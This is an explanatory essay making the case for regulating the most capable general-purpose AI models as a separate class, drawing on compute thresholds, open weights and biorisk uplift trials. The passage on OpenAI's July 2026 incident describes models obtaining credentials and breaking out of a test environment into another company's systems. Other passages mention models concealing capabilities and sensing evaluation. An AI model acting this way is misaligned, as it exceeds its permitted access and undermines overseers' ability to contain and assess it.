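# The case for regulating the most capable general-purpose AI models as a separate class

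## Frontier models and the 2023 proposal to regulate them

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can handle many kinds of task and is at or near the highest level of capability developers have reached. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Such a model could have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm to public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments regulate frontier models as a separate class, with duties for developers during training, at release and afterwards. Many existing or planned AI rules at the time instead applied to particular uses of AI, such as policing or critical infrastructure.

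### How developers make a foundation model

Frontier models are a kind of foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which did a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. Governments often use "general-purpose AI" to mean much the same thing. Anderljung and colleagues avoided that phrase because the European Union's AI Act, then in draft, already used it, and because they had a narrower class in mind.

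A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. An algorithm sets these numbers, rather than an engineer. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, images or audio. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next word or piece of a word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever it predicts wrongly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

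Pre-training produces a "base model" that contains a broad range of information. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may fine-tune it by continuing its training on a narrower dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a checker can verify as correct. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. This is one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm or being used for it.

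The public uses systems built around models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. These systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer with less human help. A product's capabilities and safety therefore depend partly on components outside the model's weights. Many products from different companies can also use the same model. This is a large part of the appeal of regulating models, because a fault corrected in the model need not be corrected separately in every product.

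Frontier models are also expensive to build. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with the tens of millions Anderljung and colleagues cited in 2023. Running a finished model costs far less. Many people can therefore use a frontier model, but few organisations can make one, so a regulator that focuses on developers has few to oversee. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal relied on this. If millions of actors could afford to build such models, they wrote, regulators might have to focus more on how the models are used and on defending against dangerous uses.

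### What training compute measures

Since a regulator cannot inspect the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, much of the debate concerns a quantity the developer knows in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total differs from the speed of the hardware, which engineers state in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one such chip running for a week performs

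312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a very large training run, probably larger than any carried out by mid-2023. They estimated that the computation alone would cost around $100 million or more. At their rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would have to run continuously for about a year to complete it.

Regulators are interested in training compute because it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error on its training task falls as training compute increases. Lower error tends to bring greater ability, although nobody can reliably predict from it when a particular ability will appear. A developer plans the amount of compute before training begins, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm it afterwards without learning how the model works. A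 law can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties apply or the law presumes a risk.

Heim and Koessler favour thresholds based on training compute, but they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while answering. Training totals leave out the compute used while answering. Two models with the same training compute can now differ considerably in what they can do.

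### Hosted models and open-weight models

After training, the developer decides who gets the weights. If the developer hosts the model, the weights stay on servers it controls, and users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The developer can monitor this traffic, add a filter, fix a fault for all users at once, block a customer, or withdraw the model after release. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the modified version still runs on servers the developer controls.

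An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but most do not meet programmers' definition of the term, because the developer withholds the training data and code or restricts use by licence. Open weights have considerable practical benefits. A university can study a model it could not afford to train, a small firm can adapt one to a minority language, and a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere.

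The same freedom removes the developer's means of control. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune away the trained refusals and run the resulting model without filters or monitoring. The developer also cannot recall the model. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which hinders casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. The developer therefore has to judge an open-weight model's dangers correctly before release, whereas a mistake about a hosted model can be at least partly corrected afterwards.

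### Who wrote the 2023 paper and what they asked for

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* was published on 6 July 2023 with 24 authors. It lists two of its six lead authors, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, as OpenAI staff and a third, Joslyn Barnhart, as Google DeepMind staff. The other three were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford; Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience; and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution. The remaining 18 authors included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, other staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people from universities, policy institutes and a law firm.

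Half of the lead authors worked for companies that the rules would bind. They knew the technology first-hand, and their employers had a stake in the outcome. The paper itself warns that rules built on industry's expertise could favour industry, and that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them.

A note under the author list states that authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim by the individual or their employer, so the paper should not be cited as the agreed position of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Some authors preferred a different definition of the class, and in 2024 Hooker published a critique of training compute as a proxy for risk, to which Heim and Koessler replied.

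Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and capabilities spread quickly. They asked governments to set up processes for writing safety standards, require developers to register and report, and ensure that developers comply. The compliance options they described ranged from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that could issue fines, to a required licence for widely releasing a frontier model. They also considered requiring a licence to develop one, because thieves can take the weights before release and companies use their models internally before selling them.

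*Frontier AI Regulation* supported licensing, its strictest option, only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It cautioned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The scheme was meant to operate alongside rules on particular uses of AI.

### The definition and what it leaves out

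Anderljung and colleagues counted a foundation model as a frontier model if it was so capable that it "could possess dangerous capabilities" and so put public safety at severe risk. By severe they meant significant physical harm or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, whether through deliberate misuse or by accident. Their examples were a model that allows a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons, one that produces highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, one with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and one that evades human control by deception. They did not claim to know where the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" should be.

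The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. If it covered only models that do have them, a model would fall within it only after somebody had discovered those capabilities, which is too late for several of the paper's precautions, such as assessing the risk before training starts. The class therefore needs an observable criterion for membership. Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art and, as a first approximation, at very large training compute. They accepted that any such test would catch some harmless models, so they wanted clear exemptions, for example for everything below 10^26 FLOP, to leave small and academic developers in no doubt that they were outside the class. If assessment showed that a model inside the class was very unlikely to pose a severe risk, the scheme would place no further restriction on its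 release.

The definition excludes narrow models, including some that are plainly dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They exclude such tools because whoever builds one intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so existing law should already apply. Where it does not, they say legislators should amend it urgently. The developer of a foundation model, by contrast, may not know what the model can do. A foundation model would still count as a frontier model if someone could fine-tune it to be severely dangerous in one narrow field.

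The boundary between narrow and general-purpose models is not always clear. Anderljung and colleagues treat a model that only generates music as narrow, while Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Models trained on biological data are among those a regulator would most want to classify correctly. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that "broad data" and "a wide range of tasks" may be too vague for a legal definition, and they had no fully satisfactory replacement.

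Membership also changes over time. A model that qualifies today might stop qualifying once society has better defences against what it can do, or once researchers understand the risk better and find it small. More efficient algorithms add models to the class by letting developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses models it should cover. Anderljung and colleagues called the class a "dynamic category", and one of their suggestions was a threshold that falls by formula as newer models do better on standard tests.

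Some of the authors would instead have defined frontier development as development that aims at novel and broad capabilities and pushes the limit of what AI can do. In practice, that might mean any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use. A regulator could apply this definition without first judging how dangerous a model is likely to be, which the main definition requires and which nobody could do reliably in 2023. The majority's definition, however, ties every duty to public safety. The two definitions cover much the same models as long as the newest and largest models are also the most likely to be dangerous. They diverge as models age, because a dangerous model that competitors have overtaken is just as dangerous as before but no longer at the limit of capability.

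In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the foundation models then in use posed risks but did not appear capable of severely threatening public safety. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation could be. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

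Legislatures have since written such classes into law. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal counterpart, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in the House of Representatives in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

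## The argument in steps that can be checked

Anderljung and colleagues did not number their premises, but their case comes down to five claims and a conclusion.

1. Some foundation models could enable severe harm to public safety.
2. The capabilities behind that harm can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them.
3. Safeguards on released models are unreliable.
4. Capabilities spread quickly, including to people no regulator can reach.
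5. Only a few well-funded developers can build the most capable models.

Therefore, government oversight should begin while a model is still in development, and it should cover only a narrow class of models.

The claims about surprise, safeguards and spread correspond to the paper's three problems. The possibility of severe harm is part of its definition of a frontier model, and the small number of developers appears in a closing list of assumptions that Anderljung and colleagues wanted others to scrutinise. The two halves of the conclusion have different support, so it is possible to accept one and reject the other. The case for starting early depends on harm, surprise, safeguards and spread, while the case for a narrow class depends mostly on how many developers there are.

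### How the claims work together

Many products can do severe harm, and governments often respond by punishing negligence or ordering a recall. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models whose harms would be too serious for remedies after the event to be enough. The claims about surprise, safeguards and spread explain why those remedies might fail.

Suppose a developer releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and nobody knows it can. The developer has no filter written for this ability, so only its general safeguards might block some requests. If a user later discovers the ability, the developer can still withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. A developer may therefore not learn how important it was to contain a model until after the model has spread. *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article from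 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also argues that rules which react to a model's spread are likely to be ineffective because nobody can reverse that spread.

Aviation and other hazardous industries became safer by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives four reasons why this may not work for frontier AI: some harms could be irreversible or global, capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist, a model might conceal what it can do, and competition may push developers to put speed ahead of safety. Irreversible harm seems the most important of these reasons, and competition is not unique to AI.

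All of this supports testing before release. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted oversight during development, partly for reasons that do not depend on release. They noted that a model could be stolen or used internally, and that a developer might never release it widely but use it to create other things to sell. They cited US precedents, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

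An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 strengthens this part of the case. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), OpenAI was running several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rules that applied only to public release would not have covered this test. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats such risks as largely a problem of containment and deployment, and correctly points out that an organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. But the containment a developer needs depends on what its models can do, and OpenAI misjudged how much it needed.

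### Why rules for particular sectors would leave a gap

To write rules for a sector, a regulator has to know who the users are and roughly what they might do. If a model open to the public has an unknown capability, the regulator knows neither. A rule that hospitals must check AI diagnoses, for example, does not affect someone at home who asks the same model for help growing a pathogen. Anderljung and colleagues considered sector rules valuable but expected criminals, terrorists and hostile states to be much harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries.

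In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its consultation response of February 2024, the UK government still preferred to regulate uses for the large majority of AI systems. It accepted, however, that highly capable general-purpose systems do not fit within any one regulator's remit, and that the organisations using them may be poorly placed to assess or reduce the risks. In a fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that another company has built on a foreign developer's foundation model, and the tool discriminates against an applicant. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm did not build the tool or train the model. Discrimination differs from a biological attack, but in both cases the party best able to correct the model may have no legal duty to do so. The government thought narrow systems more likely to fall within an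 existing regulator's remit, which is consistent with their exclusion from the 2023 paper.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that developers can adjust a model's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests, but their customers cannot. It also gives a reason it calls more speculative: if much of the economy comes to depend on a few models, a fault in one could cause failures in many places at once, as the failure of a large bank can. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where one of the 2023 paper's lead authors worked, has argued that purely sectoral rules could also overburden smaller companies.

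These reasons support adding duties for developers and do not weaken the case for regulating uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* compares doing both to the regulation of medicine, where a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe enough to sell and a doctor must still prescribe it properly.

### A worked example: the value of testing before release

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has an undetected capability that would cause 100 units of harm. A test before release finds half of such capabilities, and when it finds one, the developer fixes the problem or withholds the model. If nobody tests the model, people discover the capability after release, and the developer tries to withdraw the model.

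If withdrawal prevents 80% of the harm, a dangerous release does 20 units of harm. Averaged over all releases, that is 5% of 20, or 1 unit. The test catches half of the dangerous models, so it saves 0.5 units per release. If withdrawal is impossible, a dangerous release does the full 100 units of harm, the average is 5 units, and the same test saves 2.5. In general:

harm saved = chance of a hidden capability × share the test finds × harm × share that withdrawal cannot prevent

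The table changes one number at a time and gives the average harm saved per release.

| Change | Withdrawal prevents 80% of harm | Withdrawal is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The test finds every hidden capability | 1 | 5 |
| The test finds one in ten | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The chance of a hidden capability is 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The chance of a hidden capability is 50% | 5 | 25 |

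The test is five times as valuable when the developer cannot withdraw the model, whereas perfecting the test only doubles its value. Even a poor test that finds one dangerous capability in ten prevents as much harm from a model nobody can recall as the original test does from one the developer can withdraw. The claim about spread therefore has the greatest influence on where testing matters most, and it favours testing open-weight models with particular care. Safeguards widen the difference. If general safeguards on the hosted model stopped half of the remaining harm, the test would prevent only 0.25 units there, but it would still prevent 2.5 for an open-weight model whose users had removed the safeguards.

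The chance of a hidden capability is much less certain than the other numbers. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reports that experts' and forecasters' estimates of the worst risks from AI differed by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Those estimates covered AI's extreme risks in general, so they do not translate directly to this example, but the last two rows of the table differ by the same factor, and the value of the test differs with them. Whether testing is worth requiring depends mainly on the likelihood and size of the harm.

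Tests also stop some harmless models. Suppose the test wrongly blocks 10% of them and each blocked release loses 10 units of benefit. The average loss is 95% × 10% × 10, or 0.95 units. That is more than the 0.5 units saved when withdrawal works, but well below the 2.5 saved when it does not. Under these assumptions, a regulator would require the test for open-weight models but not for hosted ones. The cost of carrying out the test would add to the loss.

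Passing the test also does not show that a model is safe. Of 1,000 releases, 50 carry the hidden capability and the test catches 25. The other 25 are among the 975 models that pass, so a model that passes still has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% before the test. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* explains why this problem is hard to remove. A tester who sees a model lie once in a hundred tests knows that it can lie, but one who sees no lies has learned only about those hundred situations. The article concludes that testing alone cannot protect the public and recommends adding other measures, such as liability. This limits the case for early oversight but does not defeat it, because a test that misses half of the dangerous models can still be worth having.

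A model may also gain capabilities after the test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements that come from longer computation when the model is used, from better tools and scaffolding, or from restricted data such as a government's undisclosed software vulnerabilities. These gains make it harder to get a model to show the full extent of what it can do, which is called elicitation. Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which has to do such tests. If they are right, a test before release can find a smaller share of the dangers, and it is more important for the developer to keep control afterwards. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment about every three months after release, but that helps much less with a model that the developer can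 no longer restrict.

The example also treats each release as a single decision. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a work of economic theory, adds that restraint with an irreversible technology keeps open the option of stopping later, after people have learned more. But people also learn by using a technology, so waiting slows that learning. *Technology Speed Limits* concludes in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI training runs was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

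### Strong and weak readings

Each of the five claims has a modest version and a sweeping one, and people who disagree about frontier regulation are sometimes arguing about different versions.

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | A coming model could plausibly give substantial help to someone attempting severe harm | Existing models already make severe harm much more likely |
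| Surprise | Developers sometimes miss dangerous capabilities that more thorough work would reveal | No forecast or test can reliably reveal dangerous capabilities |
| Safeguards | Determined users sometimes get past them | Determined users will always get past them |
| Spread | Others often match a new capability within a year or two, and regulators cannot reach all of them | Everyone soon acquires every new capability, whatever regulators do |
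| Few developers | Few organisations can build the most capable models of the day | Few organisations will ever be able to build a dangerous model |

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues made the weak claim about harm. Three of them wrote in a short summary of their paper that the probability of the next generation of models having dangerous capabilities was "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted regulation.

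The case for early oversight is strongest if dangerous capabilities are easy to miss but possible to find, and if they spread fast but a developer can still delay the spread. Stronger claims about surprise and spread would weaken the case. If no test could find a dangerous capability, testing before release would not help. If everyone soon acquired every capability regardless of the rules, overseeing the first developer would delay the spread only briefly.

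The last claim supports a narrow class only if it means that dangerous models will remain expensive, at least until society has built defences against them. The weaker claim, that the most capable models will always be expensive, may be true but is not enough. As better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous level of ability, small developers will eventually reach that level with models that are no longer at the frontier and so fall outside the class.

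### Evidence that would settle each claim, and what would remain without it

The claim about severe harm concerns added risk, since Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. The most direct evidence is therefore a controlled trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the means they already had. A large gain among novices doing realistic work would support the claim. Repeated trials that found no meaningful gain would count heavily against it, provided that they used the most capable models without refusals and had enough participants to detect a gain. Evidence that some other obstacle, such as obtaining materials, stops nearly all attackers would also count heavily against it. These results would apply only to the models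 and harms tested. If the claim failed altogether, the separate class would lose its purpose. A light duty to report on the largest models might still be justified as a precaution, but mandatory testing and licences would be hard to defend on grounds of public safety.

To test the claim that models' dangerous capabilities surprise their developers, developers would have to record what they expect a model to be able to do, both before training and before release. Others could then compare the record with what users later discover. Dangerous capabilities missing from the record would support the claim, and a long run of accurate forecasts of such capabilities would refute it. A smooth rise in average test scores would not refute it, because one ability can improve suddenly while the average rises steadily. If forecasts were reliable, oversight could still begin during development, since the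 weights could leak, but the law could cover only the models that developers expected to be dangerous. A developer that went ahead with such a model would know what it was building, like someone who designs a narrow tool to find toxic molecules, so regulators could rely more on ordinary liability.

The useful evidence about safeguards comes from attacks. The weak reading holds if independent testers keep getting past a hosted model's protections with modest resources, but not for a model that skilled and well-funded attackers fail to break over a long period. An open-weight model would have to meet a higher standard, because its safeguards would need to survive fine-tuning by people who want to remove them. If safeguards were reliable, a developer could sell access to a model with dangerous capabilities, and a regulator could concentrate on checking the safeguards and the security of the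 weights. The case for assessing open-weight models before release would still stand unless their safeguards were equally durable.

Researchers can measure how fast a dangerous capability spreads by recording the time between one developer's first demonstration of it and its appearance in models that others control, especially models anyone can download. Short delays would support the claim, and long or growing ones would weaken it. A single theft of a model's weights could also undo a long lead. If capabilities spread slowly and developers kept their weights secure, the worked example would move towards its 0.5-unit case, and governments could rely more on limited releases, followed by correction or withdrawal. Anderljung and colleagues themselves described gradual release to groups of users as a key way developers had learned what their models could do.

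Frontier developers are relatively easy to count, but it is harder to establish how cheaply someone could build a dangerously capable model. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that existing governance depends on a "Big Compute" assumption about capability and infrastructure, which may fail as smaller, decentralised models improve and become easier to train without detection. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a model with about 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models by computing for longer as it answered. This shows one way small models can improve, but not that they can do anything severely dangerous. If a small group built a severely dangerous model on a modest budget, it would refute the strong reading.

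Overseeing the leading developers early would still help somewhat in that case, because they would probably reach new capabilities first and their test results could give everyone else some warning. But controlling a handful of companies would no longer contain the danger. A wider class might include thousands of developers, many of them harmless, and some of the dangerous ones would be beyond any regulator's reach. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought regulators might have to put more effort into defence. One defence they recommended regardless was for companies that make DNA to order to screen the orders for dangerous sequences.

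## Whether the models can cause severe harm

Most of the public evidence on severe harm concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. In biology, researchers have compared novices attempting laboratory work with and without a model's help. In cybersecurity, they usually give a model a computer network to attack and record how far it gets. The cyber results are more striking, but the main ones do not compare attackers with and without a model.

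### How to judge a claim of dangerous capability

A claim of uplift depends on whom the researchers compare. SecureBio, a US non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices using language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Uplift concerns what a person can do with a model, so the models' own scores don't measure it. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the novices' 28% with the score of similar novices who have only a search engine. The novices also scored only about half as high as the models did alone. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but the novices probably also failed to get at knowledge their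 models had.

Answering test questions is very different from building a weapon, so more realistic tasks give better evidence. Still, every experiment simplifies something. An attack on a simulated network that nobody is defending is easier than a real one, while novices in a trial have a harder time than they would in reality if they aren't allowed to ask other people for help.

Test results also depend on whether the testers switched off the safeguards. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights would get, while a test with safeguards measures what users can do with the product. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of one Anthropic model. Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available and blocks most biology research tasks, while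 Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and organisations must apply to use it. A test result for Mythos therefore does not show what the public can get from Fable.

Developers do most of the testing for severe harm. They can run a model without safeguards and see results that nobody else can, but they choose what to publish. They also have reasons to understate a danger, since it may bring new duties, and to exaggerate it, since it makes the model seem impressive. Outside testers are more independent, but they usually need the developer's permission. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model but reported that it refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%.

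A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompting or tools. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that both new Claude versions said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

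### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI models help people with biology laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Two funders, including the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

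Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist, but too few people finished in either group to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

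Partial results slightly favoured the model group. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that access lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. On this analysis, there was about an 85% chance that the effect was positive.

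How much risk a multiplier adds depends on the original chance of success and on how many people try. Multiplying by 1.4 raises a 10% chance to 14%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only 1.4 in a million. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) observes that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise, which is one reason such attacks are rare. A trial with paid volunteers can help estimate how much a model adds to a novice's skill, but not how many people with violent aims would use it.

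The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work only during four-hour sessions and could not study at home, restrictions a determined attacker would not face. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

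### Why the novices failed

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out whether novices failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them bad advice. The next generation of models could change the result if the problem was bad advice, but a better chatbot might not help novices much if they lacked manual skill. The three researchers work at SecureBio and carried out the analysis with the research organisation RAND.

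A reanalysis looked closely at one task that began with a planning step on a computer. In the model group, 60 people reached this step, and the original analysis credited 56 of them with requesting the right materials. But their notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is a generous estimate, since people who planned well may also have worked more carefully.

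Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly told Hindustan Times that the 2025 models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that seeing a technique done was still important.

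*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a paper by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a novice's inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the people without models managed the cell task, far more than the researchers had expected. The argument has limits, though, since only about one in fifteen of the same group completed the core sequence.

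Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models by late November 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), an outside firm had the model run a simulated laboratory project by itself and found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result in the simulated project. It also quotes two pandemic experts who tested the model without safeguards and found it weak at devising new biological threats. None of these tests measures what a novice could do in a real laboratory.

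The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that might eventually fill this gap. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports funding of £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of the lab's money could come from the companies whose models it studies.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's assessments sound more worrying than the trial. The company sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

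The trial and the CB-1 designation can both be right because they answer different questions. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic thought the model had likely crossed CB-1 because it could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts time. Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners could finish the work, and a beginner may be unable to carry out instructions that an expert would find useful. The models were also about a year apart, and Anthropic does not need proof of uplift to treat a threshold as reached. Its view of the uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons can be quite close to the trial's findings. In June 2026, it described the uplift from a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, as limited, though it was uncertain.

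CB-2 is a much higher threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to describe a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires one that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a skilled team without being able to replace its best scientist. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, even though it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

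Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the newest evidence on CB-2, which comes from an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The model therefore seems to save experts considerable time without supplying the judgment that CB-2 requires. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed that conclusion. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same conclusion for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, points out how much it depends on exercises with human participants. Such exercises are slow and expensive,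 and outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

### Attacks on a simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Such simulations, known as cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a long plan, whereas most earlier tests consisted of separate puzzles.

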